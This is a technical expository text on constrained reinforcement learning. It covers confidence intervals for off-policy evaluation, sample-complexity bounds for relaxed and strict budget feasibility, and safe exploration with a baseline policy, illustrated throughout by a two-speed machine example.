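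They also tested the method on a marketing problem, using a simulator fitted to data from a large company's website. A policy chose between two classes of advertisement over 20 steps. The existing policy earned 0.0765 clicks per user and a new one earned 0.086. With data from 2 million simulated users of the existing policy, the 95% lower bound for the new one was 0.077, just above the existing policy's value. With 5 million, it was 0.0803. This was an early demonstration that logged data can justify deploying a policy that has never been run, although detecting a 12% improvement took millions of runs.

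Truncation can't remove the horizon problem. In the ten-step example, if the target policy's scaled return is always 1, 100,000 logged runs typically give a lower bound of about 0.64, and 10,000 runs give a lower bound below zero.

If the target policy uses actions that never appear in the log, importance sampling omits the runs that contain them. When rewards are never negative, this makes the estimate too low, so a lower bound stays valid, as Thomas and colleagues prove. The same omission makes a cost estimate too low, as does truncation, and underestimating a cost is dangerous. Applying the bound to savings instead of costs fixes this. The machine's total cost $C$ can't exceed 9, so the saving $9 - C$ is never negative. If $L$ is a lower bound on the expected saving, then $9 - L$ is a valid upper bound on the expected cost, because it treats every missing run as if it cost 9.

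### Intervals for an average and for a single run

Bootstrapping, done here by resampling whole logged runs, usually gives tighter confidence intervals than concentration inequalities do. Hanna and colleagues report that, in earlier work, bootstrapping weighted returns needed about a tenth as much data. They bootstrap model-based and weighted doubly robust estimates, which further reduced the data needed in two simulated tasks. However, the bootstrap only approximates the permitted error rate and doesn't guarantee that the actual rate stays within it for a finite sample. In their tests, the actual error rates were near or below 5%, except with extremely few runs.

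In one test, the model-based method's lower bound converged to a wrong value because its class of models excluded the true dynamics. That bound was too low, so it was loose but still valid. A wrong model could also produce a lower bound that is too high.

CoinDICE computes an interval without resampling. It considers every way of giving the logged transitions slightly unequal weights, subject to the flow equations, and reports the range of values that result. A parameter $\xi$ limits how unequal the weights can be, and it is 3.84 for an asymptotic 95% interval. Dai and colleagues also prove a finite-sample version, which requires $\xi$ to be at least 99, even ignoring the terms that depend on $n$ and the function classes. That increase alone makes the interval about five times as wide. Their experiments used the asymptotic version. In two small tasks, its intervals were narrower than those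 based on importance sampling, and their coverage was closer to the nominal probability. The theorems assume that transitions are independent, but consecutive steps of one run are dependent.

In *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020) obtain a finite-sample interval for a policy's value without using weights or logging probabilities. They consider every candidate value function that satisfies the Bellman equation closely enough on the data, and report the lowest and highest policy values these functions give. The guarantee holds only if the chosen function class contains the true value function.

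Conformal intervals predict the return of the next run, whereas the methods above estimate the average over all runs. Suppose 99 past runs and one future run all come from the same policy. The future return is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so for any distribution of returns, it is at most the 95th smallest past return with at least 95% probability. If the past runs come from a logging policy instead, each gets an importance weight, and the finite-sample guarantee is exact only if the weights are exact.

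| Method | What the interval covers | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Expected return, lower bound | Finite-sample, with known logging probabilities |
| Feng and colleagues | Expected return | Finite-sample, if the function class contains the truth |
| Dai and colleagues, as tested | Expected return | Asymptotic |
| Bootstrap | Expected return | Asymptotic |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Return of one run | Finite-sample, with exact weights |

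An interval for the average shrinks towards zero width as data accumulate, but an interval for one run does not. A CMDP budget applies only to the average. The earlier policy whose costs all fall in one run out of ten has an expected cost of 10, yet an 85% upper limit for its next run's cost can be zero. A hospital that cares about each patient may want the limit for one run, but it then needs a level high enough to include the rare bad cases.

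### The 2026 model-based bootstrap

Wang and colleagues' bootstrap generates new runs instead of resampling old ones. It estimates a model from the counts, simulates $n$ runs of the logging policy in that model, applies the plug-in estimator to them and records how far the result is from the original estimate. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of errors, whose quantiles determine the confidence interval. Since the model combines transitions from different runs, the method also works with logs that contain only fragments of runs. If the logging policy is unknown, its action frequencies in the log can replace it. The coverage probability provably converges to the nominal level as $n$ grows, provided that the log can contain every state-action pair the target policy uses.

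They compared the method with resampling whole episodes and resampling single transitions, using 100 resamples and repeating each experiment 100 times. The first environment has two states, ten steps and transition probabilities that change over time. With 100 off-policy runs, the method's 95% intervals averaged 1.36 wide, compared with 1.53 for resampling episodes and 1.77 for resampling transitions. The intervals contained the true value in 93%, 92% and 93% of repetitions, respectively, so the method's narrower intervals were no less reliable. With 1,000 runs, all three widths were about 0.39.

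The other environment, cliff walking, is a grid in which each step has a reward of −1 and falling off a cliff has a reward of −50. The agent often slips in a random direction. The target policy is nearly optimal, and a more random policy produced the log. Each cell below gives the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value, followed by their average width.

| Logged runs | Model-based bootstrap | Resampling episodes | Resampling transitions |
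|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72%, 687 | 93%, 944 | 99%, 2,370 |
| 100 | 86%, 96 | 99%, 67 | 100%, 264 |
| 200 | 88%, 5.57 | 94%, 5.56 | 90%, 5.54 |
| 500 | 95%, 3.50 | 93%, 3.52 | 95%, 3.49 |
| 1,000 | 94%, 2.50 | 94%, 2.47 | 95%, 2.52 |

With 50 runs, the shortest interval was the least reliable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to severe distribution shift, meaning that the log seldom contains the actions the target policy would take. They don't explain how the shift has this effect, but the cause is probably that some outcomes of those actions are missing from the log. Suppose the log contains "right" only once in some state, and the agent did move right. The estimated model then gives that move a probability of 1, although the agent would end up elsewhere 30% of the time. No synthetic run contains the missing slips, so the recomputed estimates are closer to each other than to the true value,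 and the interval is short and in the wrong place. Resampling episodes can't supply the missing slips either. But leaving out a whole run removes all its rare transitions at once, which probably makes the estimates vary more and the intervals wider.

Average width is not a reliable guide, though. With 100 runs, the model-based intervals were wider on average than those from resampling episodes but contained the true value less often. The average width of the model-based intervals was 96 at the 95% level and only 12 at the 90% level, which suggests that most are short and a few very wide ones raise the average.

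With 50 runs, resampling episodes gave an interval 944 wide, which is useless when the penalty for a fall is 50. At that sample size, both methods also had a median error of more than 550 in the estimated variance. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method consistently outperforms episode resampling with small off-policy samples. The cliff-walking results contradict this if the intervals must achieve their stated confidence level.

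### Synthetic runs that need a correction

If real runs are scarce, an evaluator can use a generative model to produce any number of synthetic ones. Simply adding these to the log reduces the sampling error but not the generator's bias. In *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025), importance sampling on the combined data gave a narrow 95% interval that missed the true value in all four test domains. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, the interval was 0.008 wide and the true value was −0.56.

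Their estimator for the average return, DR-PPI, uses real runs to correct that bias. It fits the generator on half of the log, simulates the target policy and corrects the result with the other half, $D_2$:

$$\widehat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \widetilde G_i + \frac{1}{|D_2|}\sum_{j \in D_2}\big(\rho_j G_j - \overline{G}_j\big)$$

The $\widetilde G_i$ are synthetic returns, and $\overline{G}_j$ is the average synthetic return from the same start state as real run $j$. The estimator then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Its confidence interval is asymptotically valid even if the generator is wrong. In tests with 25 or 50 repetitions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value 96% to 98% of the time.

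The gain in precision was small. In the sepsis simulator, the interval was 1.19 wide, compared with 1.48 for bootstrapped importance sampling on real data alone. It was 3% narrower than this baseline in an inventory problem and slightly wider in a robotics task and on hospital records. The gain is limited because the correction still contains the full importance weights, and the synthetic average removes only the variation between start states. If all runs start in the same state, as the machine's do, the synthetic terms cancel on average, leaving ordinary importance sampling.

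Mandyam and colleagues recommend using the narrower of their interval and the bootstrap interval. Choosing between two 95% intervals after seeing them can lower coverage to 90%. They also cap the largest weights, which adds a bias that their theorem doesn't account for.

The other method, CP-Gen, gives an interval for the value from one given start state. It builds a conformal band for the difference between a real return and a synthetic one, then adds the band to the average synthetic return. The theorem covers the difference for a single pair of runs, but it doesn't guarantee that the band contains the average difference. If the difference is zero for 98% of pairs and 1,000 for the rest, a 95% band can contain only zero even though the average difference is 20. In the experiments, the intervals contained the true value in 92% to 98% of repetitions.

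### Choosing an estimator, or declining to estimate

The evaluator first checks whether the log contains enough information to estimate the policy's performance, then chooses a method based on what they know about the log. The following workable procedure draws on the recommendations of Hanna and colleagues.

1. Fix the target policy, the budget and the confidence level before computing any result. If the log helped to select the policy, use separate runs for the evaluation, because of selection bias.
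2. Check the coverage of the data. In a small problem, count how often each pair that the target policy would use appears in the log. With importance weights, compute the effective sample size $(\sum\rho)^2/\sum\rho^2$, which is about 10 for 10,240 logs in the ten-step example. Also check that the weights average about 1. A much lower average means that the log lacks many of the runs the target policy would produce.
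3. If the guarantee must be strict and the logging probabilities are known, use truncated importance sampling, with savings in place of costs. If an approximate guarantee is enough, bootstrap a doubly robust estimate when the model is doubtful, or a plug-in estimate when it predicts held-out transitions well.
4. If the logging probabilities are unknown, use a plug-in or density-ratio estimator. These are also preferable for a deterministic target policy, for which most importance weights are zero. If an important state variable is missing from the log, neither is safe.
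5. Compute a lower bound for the value and an upper bound for the cost value, each with error probability $\delta/2$. Check the data for both, because a log can contain plenty of ordinary rewards and hardly any of the rare events that cause the costs.
6. Decline to give a single estimate if the target policy depends on pairs that the log doesn't contain, if a few runs carry most of the weight, or if two suitable estimators disagree by more than their intervals allow. Report the range of values that the data permit instead.

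The assumption about missing pairs matters in the last step. In their Mountain Car experiment, Hanna and colleagues let the model stay in the same state whenever data for a pair were missing. Each extra step in Mountain Car earns −1, so this assumption makes the estimate pessimistic. For a cost, it can make the estimate optimistic. Suppose the operator has only ever run the machine fast, knows the repair rate, the breakdown rate of "fast" and all rewards, and wants to evaluate the policy that runs fast with probability 0.386. More than half of that policy's discounted steps would be slow, and the log contains no slow steps. If the model assumes that a slow step leaves the machine working, the estimated cost value is 1.12, well below the true value of 1.5, which equals the budget.

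Without that assumption, the log does not determine the breakdown rate of "slow", so the cost value lies between 1.12 and 5.31 and the value lies between 3.54 and 6.70. The operator should report these ranges and not say whether the policy meets the budget.

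## Working out how much data is needed to find a good constrained policy

Evaluating a given policy requires data only on the states and actions it visits, but finding a good policy requires data on all states and actions, because an untried action might be the best one. The learner also uses the data to choose its policy, so it tends to pick one whose estimated value is too high or whose estimated cost is too low.

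One remedy is to make the estimates accurate for every policy at once. With 100 states and 10 actions there are $10^{100}$ deterministic policies. A union bound over all of them raises the logarithm in Hoeffding's inequality from 3.7 to 234 at $\delta = 0.05$, so the learner needs about 63 times as much data as for a single policy. In general, this approach multiplies the data needed by roughly $S$, the number of states. Much of the theory in this area is about avoiding that factor.

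### Relaxed and strict feasibility

A sample-complexity bound has to specify what counts as success. Let $V^*$ be the constrained optimum and $\hat\pi$ the policy that the learner returns. Under both standards, $\hat\pi$ must satisfy the following with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{relaxed feasibility:}\quad & V^{\hat\pi} \ge V^* - \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad V_c^{\hat\pi} \le b + \varepsilon \\
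\text{strict feasibility:}\quad & V^{\hat\pi} \ge V^* - \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad V_c^{\hat\pi} \le b
\end{aligned}$$

For the machine with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a policy needs a value of at least 5.91. Its cost value may be up to 2.0 under the relaxed standard and up to 1.5 under the strict one. "Always slow" fails both standards because its value is only 5.55.

Strict feasibility still allows the learner to fail with probability $\delta$. It also limits only the expected cost of the returned policy, so individual runs of that policy may exceed the budget, and so may the policies the learner tries while learning.

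### Learning with a simulator

Vaswani and colleagues assume that the learner can query a generative model. Their constraint keeps a second reward above a threshold, so the directions are reversed here to fit a cost budget. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw $N$ next states for each of the $SA$ state-action pairs and compute the observed frequencies.
2. Add a small random number to each reward.
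3. Build a CMDP from these frequencies and rewards, with a budget $b'$ in place of $b$. It is slightly larger than $b$ for relaxed feasibility and slightly smaller for strict feasibility.
4. Run the primal-dual loop on this estimated CMDP, rounding each price to a grid.
5. Return the mixture of all the policies that the loop produced.

Up to constants and logarithms, the total number of samples is

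$$\text{relaxed:}\ \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{strict:}\ \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2},$$

where $\zeta$ is the Slater constant. The relaxed rate is the same as for an ordinary MDP without a budget.

Loosening the budget keeps the truly optimal policy admissible in the estimated model, even if the learner overestimates that policy's cost. It also keeps the budget's Lagrange multiplier from becoming extremely large, even if the true budget is barely feasible, which is why $\zeta$ doesn't appear in the relaxed rate. The proof sets $b' = b + \tfrac38\varepsilon$, allows the loop to exceed $b'$ by another $\tfrac14\varepsilon$, and collects enough data to estimate the cost to within $\tfrac38\varepsilon$. These three margins add up to the permitted violation, $\varepsilon$. For the machine with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the loosened budget would be 1.69.

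The random numbers and the grid of Lagrange multipliers are there for the proof. For each multiplier, the loop solves an ordinary MDP. Random changes to the rewards almost certainly break ties, so each of these MDPs has a single best policy that beats the alternatives by some minimum gap. To examine the error at one state-action pair, the proof replaces it with an artificial pair that stays in the same state forever and gives a fixed reward. The best policies of these altered models can't depend on the samples from the original pair. If the fixed reward varies over a fine enough grid, the gap guarantees that one altered model has the same best policy as the unaltered model. The proof therefore needs a union bound over only a limited list of candidate policies, rather than all $10^{100}$.

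In the example with 100 states and 10 actions, at $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the gap guaranteed for every Lagrange multiplier on the grid is about $10^{-17}$. Such a small gap has little effect on the amount of data needed because it appears inside a logarithm.

A user could instead solve the estimated CMDP directly with a linear programme. Vaswani and colleagues note that, under relaxed feasibility, the known guarantee for an arbitrary solver has a factor of $S^2A$ in place of $SA$. A linear programme might still do as well on the same data, but by their account nobody has proved that it does.

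### Reading the rates

For the same example, the expressions give the following numbers.

| Standard | Slater constant $\zeta$ | Value of the expression |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | Any | 4 million |
| Strict | 1 | 400 million |
| Strict | 0.1 | 40 billion |

These numbers show how the requirements scale, but nobody should use them as sample sizes, because the rates omit large constants and logarithms. Including those from the proof raises the relaxed figure from 4 million to about a trillion.

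The powers of $1-\gamma$ look worse than they are, because values and costs also grow with the horizon. Let $e = (1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ and $z = (1-\gamma)\zeta$ be the error and the Slater constant as fractions of the effective horizon. The two expressions become

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)\,e^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)\,e^2z^2}.$$

At a fixed relative accuracy, a horizon ten times longer therefore requires ten times as much data under either standard. The strict standard requires $1/z^2$ times as much data as the relaxed one. In the table, $z$ is 0.1 or 0.01, so the factor is 100 or 10,000. If $\zeta$ had its largest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$, the two rates would be equal.

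The strict version of the algorithm needs $\zeta$ as an input. Vaswani and colleagues show that the learner can estimate it to within a factor of 2 using about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2)$ extra samples. For $\zeta = 0.1$ that is 100 million, which is small compared with 40 billion.

### Why zero violation is expensive

To avoid any violation, the learner has to aim below the budget by some margin $\Delta$ that covers its estimation error. A mixing argument in the work of Liu and colleagues bounds the reward this gives up. Take the optimal policy with probability $1 - \Delta/\zeta$ and the lowest-cost policy with probability $\Delta/\zeta$. The optimal policy costs at most $b$ and the lowest-cost policy costs $b - \zeta$, so the mixture costs at most

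$$\left(1 - \frac{\Delta}{\zeta}\right)b + \frac{\Delta}{\zeta}(b - \zeta) = b - \Delta.$$

It therefore satisfies the tightened budget. Its value is below the optimum by at most $\Delta/\zeta$ times the largest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. This loss stays within $\varepsilon$ if the margin is at most $\varepsilon\zeta(1-\gamma)$. For $\zeta = 0.1$ in the example, this limit is 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 10.

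The estimation error has to be smaller than the margin. Vaswani and colleagues bound the error in a policy's cost value by a constant times $1/\sqrt{N(1-\gamma)^3}$, up to logarithms. Setting this bound equal to the margin, $\varepsilon\zeta(1-\gamma)$, and solving for $N$ gives $1/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ samples per pair, which is the strict rate.

In some problems the loss really is this large. Vaswani and colleagues describe a choice between two actions, restated here in terms of costs. One action has a value of 10 and a cost of $b + \zeta$, and the other has a value of 0 and a cost of $b - \zeta$. The best policy picks each half of the time and has a value of 5. Now suppose that the learner overestimates the cost of the second action by 0.05 and knows everything else exactly. With $\zeta = 1$, it picks the second action 51% of the time, and its value drops by 0.13 to 4.87.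 With $\zeta = 0.1$, the same error makes it pick that action 67% of the time, and its value drops by 1.67 to 3.33.

### What the lower bound rules out

Vaswani and colleagues prove that, under strict feasibility, no algorithm that works on every CMDP of a given size can improve on the upper bound by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

Their proof constructs $SA + 1$ CMDPs that are almost identical. In each one, the agent chooses a path through a tree to one of many states, where its action determines how likely it is to stay and keep collecting reward. All the ordinary actions have the same probability of staying in the baseline CMDP, and each of the other CMDPs slightly changes that probability for exactly one action at one state. An algorithm that succeeds on all of them must tell them apart, so it has to test every state-action pair. The probabilities are so close that each test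 takes on the order of $1/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ samples. The theorem applies when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small enough.

For relaxed feasibility, the lower bound comes from ordinary MDPs. A CMDP with a budget so large that no policy can exceed it is an ordinary MDP, so an algorithm that works for all CMDPs must also solve ordinary MDPs. Demanding zero violation is thus harder in the worst case, whichever algorithm is used.

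### Learning from episodes

Most real systems have no generative model. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues published matching rates for a learner that has to start each episode at the beginning and act its way to the states it wants to learn about. With $H$ steps per episode and dynamics that may differ from step to step, the number of episodes is, again up to constants and logarithms,

$$\text{relaxed:}\ \frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{strict:}\ \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

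For $S = 100$, $A = 10$, $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the relaxed expression gives 4 million episodes, or 40 million steps. That is ten times as many transitions as in the simulator example, but there are also ten times as many distributions to learn, one per state, action and step. In both cases, the learner gets an average of 4,000 observations per distribution.

The learner has to be drawn to states it knows little about, and exploration bonuses do this. After $N$ observations of a pair at a given step, the algorithm adds to the reward, and subtracts from the cost, a bonus of the form

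$$c_1\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\,\ln(1/\delta')}{N}} + c_2\,\frac{H\ln(1/\delta')}{N}.$$

Here $\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}$ is the estimated variance of the next state's value (or cost value, for the cost bonus), and $\delta'$ is a much smaller failure probability than $\delta$, to allow for many simultaneous estimates. A rarely tried action therefore appears to have high reward and low cost. When the learner tries it, $N$ rises and the bonus shrinks. If the action is bad, the learner then stops using it.

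Subtracting a bonus from the cost makes the learner underestimate how much policies cost. Under strict feasibility, the learner compensates by planning with a smaller budget of $b - \Delta$, where $\Delta = \zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$. By the mixing argument, this margin reduces the value by at most $\varepsilon/2$.

The algorithm waits until the number of observations of a given state, action and step has doubled, then re-estimates the model's distribution for them using only the observations since the last update. With 4 million episodes, each distribution changes at most about 22 times. This discards a good part of the data, but it helps with the proof. The primal-dual form lets the algorithm plan backwards, so the values at later steps depend only on data from those steps. That independence holds only when the batch of data used for each estimate is fixed, so the proof needs a union bound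 over all possible combinations of batches. Updating after every episode would create far too many combinations, but with doubling the union bound adds only logarithmic factors.

The proof then splits the total shortfall in value over $K$ episodes into four parts:

- The change of budget loses nothing if the algorithm loosened the budget and at most $\Delta H/\zeta$ per episode if it tightened it.
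- The best policy for the changed budget looks at least as good in the model as it really is, thanks to the bonuses, so this part is never positive.
- The primal-dual loop stops before it has solved the estimated problem exactly, and running it longer makes this error as small as desired.
- The model overestimates the policies that the learner actually runs, by a total of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$.

Only the last part depends on how well the dynamics are known. The algorithm returns the mixture of the policies from all $K$ episodes, so its shortfall is their total shortfall divided by $K$. The model error contributes $\sqrt{SAH^3/K}$, which equals $\varepsilon$ when $K = SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$. For strict feasibility, the corresponding error in the cost must be smaller than $\Delta$, which gives the second rate.

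Liu and colleagues conclude that learning online is as easy as learning with a simulator. This is well supported as a claim about rates under relaxed feasibility, where their upper bound matches a lower bound for ordinary episodic MDPs. For strict feasibility, they reuse the lower bound for learning with a simulator, arguing that a learner with a simulator can imitate any online learner. But imitating one episode takes $H$ samples, so the lower bound on samples must be divided by $H$ to give a lower bound on episodes. Dynamics that differ between steps presumably supply the missing factor of $H$, but the paper doesn't prove this.

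The result covers problems with finitely many states and actions and a single constraint. It assumes that the learner knows the reward and cost functions, although the authors say it is easy to extend to unknown ones. The algorithm takes $\zeta$ as an input, which users seldom know for an unfamiliar system. It doesn't need a policy known to be safe, but its policies may exceed the budget while it learns. The strict guarantee applies to the final mixture of these policies, in which cautious episodes can offset earlier violations.

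The paper contains no experiments, and its constants suggest that the algorithm would learn very slowly as written. In the example with $\delta = 0.05$, the second term of the bonus alone is about 7.6 after 4,000 observations, and no policy can earn more than 10 in an episode. After the 4 million episodes in the relaxed expression, the bonuses would still dominate the learner's decisions.

### Long-run averages, several budgets and large state spaces

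A machine that runs for years has no natural episode length or discount factor. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, measure reward and cost per step in the long run. With a simulator, and again up to logarithms, they obtain

$$\text{relaxed:}\ \frac{SA(B+H)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{strict:}\ \frac{SA(B+H)}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

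In these expressions $H$ is a bound on the "bias span", not an episode length. The bias span is the most that the choice of starting state can change the total reward or cost over a very long run. $B$ bounds the expected time until the system leaves the states it will never return to. The machine can always return to both of its states, so $B = 0$. Its largest bias span is 1.8, for the cost under "always slow", where starting broken instead of working adds an average of 1.8 broken steps over a very long run. $H$ and $B$ describe how quickly the effect of the starting state fades, and they replace the effective horizon, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

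The algorithm solves a discounted problem with $\gamma$ very close to 1 and transfers the result. The proof needs an extra condition on how much values vary along a run. The lower bound is less complete than in the discounted case. Its part involving $H$ applies to every algorithm, but its part involving $B$ applies only to algorithms that sample all state-action pairs equally often, so an algorithm that samples informative pairs more often might do better.

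The returned policy is again a mixture, but how the mixture is interpreted matters more here. Wei and colleagues draw one deterministic policy at the start and follow it forever, so a machine that drew "always fast" would permanently exceed its budget.

Many applications have several constraints at once, such as limits on energy, wear and noise. For $d$ constraints, Buckley and colleagues multiply the relaxed rate of Vaswani and colleagues by $d$ and the strict rate by $d^3$. Three constraints would take 3 times as much data under the relaxed standard and 27 times as much under the strict one. One factor of $d$ arises because the grid of Lagrange multipliers now has $d$ dimensions, which makes the logarithm of its size $d$ times as large. These are upper bounds, and the dependence on $d$ may not be necessary. The data requirement of an earlier algorithm that Buckley and colleagues cite grows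 with $S^2$ but only with the logarithm of $d$, so its relaxed guarantee is better if there are far more constraints than states.

All these rates contain $S$, so they are useless for a robot with a camera, whose possible images are too numerous to list. Linear models are the usual first step beyond tables. They describe each state-action pair by a short list of known features and assume that the transition probabilities or values are linear in these features. Observing one pair then gives information about every pair with similar features, and the number of features takes the place of $SA$. Tables don't need this linearity assumption, and if the features omit something relevant, more data won't remove the resulting error. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work that limits both regret and violations in a linear setting, but leave extending their own rates to function approximation for future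 work.

### When a particular problem is easier

Worst-case rates may be a poor guide to how much data a specific machine needs. For the machine's three state-action pairs, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\zeta = 0.744$, the strict expression gives 2.2 million samples before any constants. That seems far too many for a machine with only three unknown probabilities.

A direct calculation supports the objection. Suppose the operator samples each pair $N$ times and computes the policy from the observed frequencies. Near the constrained optimum, the estimated cost value has a standard deviation of about $2.63/\sqrt N$. To stay within the budget, the operator aims 1.96 standard deviations below it. The true cost may then fall another 1.96 standard deviations lower, and each unit of unused budget loses 1.163 in value. The shortfall is therefore at most

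$$1.163 \times 2 \times 1.96 \times \frac{2.63}{\sqrt N} \approx \frac{12}{\sqrt N}$$

with roughly 95% confidence that both requirements hold. It drops to 0.5 at about 580 samples per pair, or 1,700 in total. The worst-case expression is more than 1,000 times larger.

The worst-case analysis allows for an error in the cost value of order $31.6/\sqrt N$, compared with $2.63/\sqrt N$ for the machine, because the next state matters much more in some CMDPs. It also allows for a price of up to 13.4 per unit of budget, compared with 1.163 for the machine. This price largely determines how much more data the strict standard needs. Without a safety margin, about 145 samples per pair are enough for relaxed feasibility on the machine. Avoiding violations takes four times as much data, whereas the rates suggest a factor of 180.

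A small Slater constant need not be a problem either. With a budget of 0.8, the machine's Slater constant is 0.044, and the strict expression rises to over 600 million. But "always slow" is then within 0.05 of the constrained optimum. If the operator knows that some policy meets the budget, the lowest-cost policy must meet it too. A few hundred samples of each pair are then enough to find out which speed breaks the machine less often and check that running at that speed gives up little value. Problems are difficult when the budget is barely feasible and a slightly larger budget would also add a lot of value, as in the two-action example with $\zeta = 0.1$, where each unit of budget is worth 50.

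Analyses that adapt to the problem can even improve the dependence on $\varepsilon$. Liu and colleagues list a 2024 result by Jiang and Ye in which the data needed for constrained MDPs grows as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 10 times as much data instead of 100 times. This is consistent with the lower bounds only if the constant multiplying $1/\varepsilon$ depends on the problem and becomes very large for the hardest ones.

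Such calculations use quantities the operator doesn't know in advance. The standard deviation of 2.63 and the price of 1.163 came from the true model. An operator can estimate both from a pilot sample, use them to choose the size of the main sample, and then test the resulting policy on fresh data. This plan is far more realistic than one based on the worst-case rates, but its 95% confidence is only approximate. If the pilot sample misses a rare and costly event, both estimates will be too low, and so will the planned sample size.

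## Collecting data without violating the constraint

In a simulator, an operator can sample every state-action pair a few hundred times without harm. On the real machine, 100 fast steps cause 20 breakdowns on average, while 100 slow steps cause five. Safe exploration means collecting such data using only policies that satisfy the constraint.

### Regret and violation

Two running totals describe how well a learner does while it learns. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy it runs in episode $k$, $V^*$ the constrained optimum and $b$ the budget. The regret after $K$ episodes is the total value lost compared with the optimum:

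$$R(K) = \sum_{k=1}^K \big(V^* - V^{\pi_k}\big)$$

There are two ways to add up the violations:

$$\text{signed:}\ \sum_{k=1}^K \big(V_c^{\pi_k} - b\big), \qquad \text{positive only:}\ \sum_{k=1}^K \max\big(V_c^{\pi_k} - b,\, 0\big)$$

Suppose the budget is 1.5, and the operator runs a policy with a cost value of 2.2 in one episode and 0.8 in the next. The differences from the budget are +0.7 and −0.7. The signed total is zero because the safe episode cancels the unsafe one, while the positive total, which counts only the amounts over budget, is 0.7.

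The gap between the signed and positive totals can become large. Suppose the operator runs each policy from the earlier primal-dual loop for one episode on the real machine. About 43.5% of these policies are "always fast", and each of those exceeds the budget by 0.97. After 1,000 episodes, the signed total is at most 3.3, but the positive total is about 420.

Regret can similarly cancel across episodes. It is −1.12 per episode for "always fast" and 0.86 for "always slow", so a learner that alternates between them appears to beat the optimum, although it exceeds the budget in every second episode. Regret is therefore informative only alongside the positive violation.

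Within an episode, cheap steps can still offset expensive ones, since a cost value is a sum. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, rule this out by adding up the excess of every step over a threshold $\tau$:

$$\sum_{k=1}^K \sum_{h=1}^H \max\big(c_h(s_h^k, a_h^k) - \tau,\, 0\big)$$

Here $c_h$ is the mean cost of the chosen action at step $h$.

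### Why safe learning needs prior knowledge

A learner can violate the constraint while learning and still return a policy that satisfies it. Suppose it runs "always fast" for 100 episodes, estimates the breakdown rate and then returns the exact constrained optimum. It meets the strict standard of feasibility, which applies only to the returned policy, but its positive violation during learning is 97.

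A learner that must be safe from its first step needs prior knowledge, because it has no data yet. Without that knowledge, any first action would be disastrous in some environment that the learner can't rule out. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls safe exploration without prior knowledge ill-posed. The prior knowledge is often a policy known to be safe, which the learner can follow at the start. It can also be an assumption that the environment is smooth, so that data about one action or place are informative about similar ones. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) argues that a learner can't enlarge its safe region without an assumption of this kind, because data from inside the region would reveal nothing about the outside.

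Their argument concerns constraints that every state must satisfy, and a budget on expected cost is less strict. The operator cannot learn how often "fast" breaks the machine by running it slow, but can still try "fast" if the worst case is bounded and the trials are rare enough. If every fast step broke the machine, "always fast" would have a cost value of 6.21. Because "always slow" leaves part of the budget of 1.5 unused, the operator could still stay within it in expectation by choosing "always fast" for a whole run with probability 0.136 and "always slow" otherwise.

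### A safe baseline, optimism and pessimism

For finite problems with an expected budget, the main method has five steps:

1. Keep a baseline policy that is known to meet the budget.
2. Use the data to compute the set of plausible models.
3. For each candidate policy, find its highest plausible value and its highest plausible cost value.
4. Among the candidates whose highest plausible cost value is within the budget, run the one with the highest plausible value. If there is none, run the baseline.
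5. Add the new data, narrow the set of models and repeat.

Pessimism about cost makes the method safe. As long as the set contains the true model, which it does with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the learner runs meets the budget. Optimism about reward serves the same purpose as the exploration bonuses described earlier and keeps the learner from abandoning "fast" after a few bad steps.

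For the machine, "always slow" is the baseline. Suppose the operator knows its cost value, 0.756, and the repair rate, but not how often "fast" breaks the machine. If $U$ is the upper limit on the cost value of "always fast", the operator can choose it for a whole run with probability $\alpha$ as long as

$$\alpha U + (1-\alpha) \times 0.756 \le 1.5, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha \le \frac{0.744}{U - 0.756}.$$

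The upper limits in this table come from the 95% Hoeffding intervals computed earlier.

| Data on "fast" | Upper limit $U$ | Highest $\alpha$ | True cost value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.21 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 5.82 |
| 20 breakdowns in 100 trials | 3.55 | 0.27 | 1.21 | 6.08 |
| 200 breakdowns in 1,000 trials | 2.84 | 0.36 | 1.37 | 6.25 |
| Full knowledge | 2.47 | 0.435 | 1.50 | 6.41 |

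The regret per run falls from 0.59 without data to 0.33 after 100 trials and 0.16 after 1,000. The data arrive slowly at first because, with $\alpha = 0.14$, the first fast run comes after about seven runs on average. A fast run of 100 steps yields about 72 fast trials, and getting from 100 trials to 1,000 takes roughly 40 more runs.

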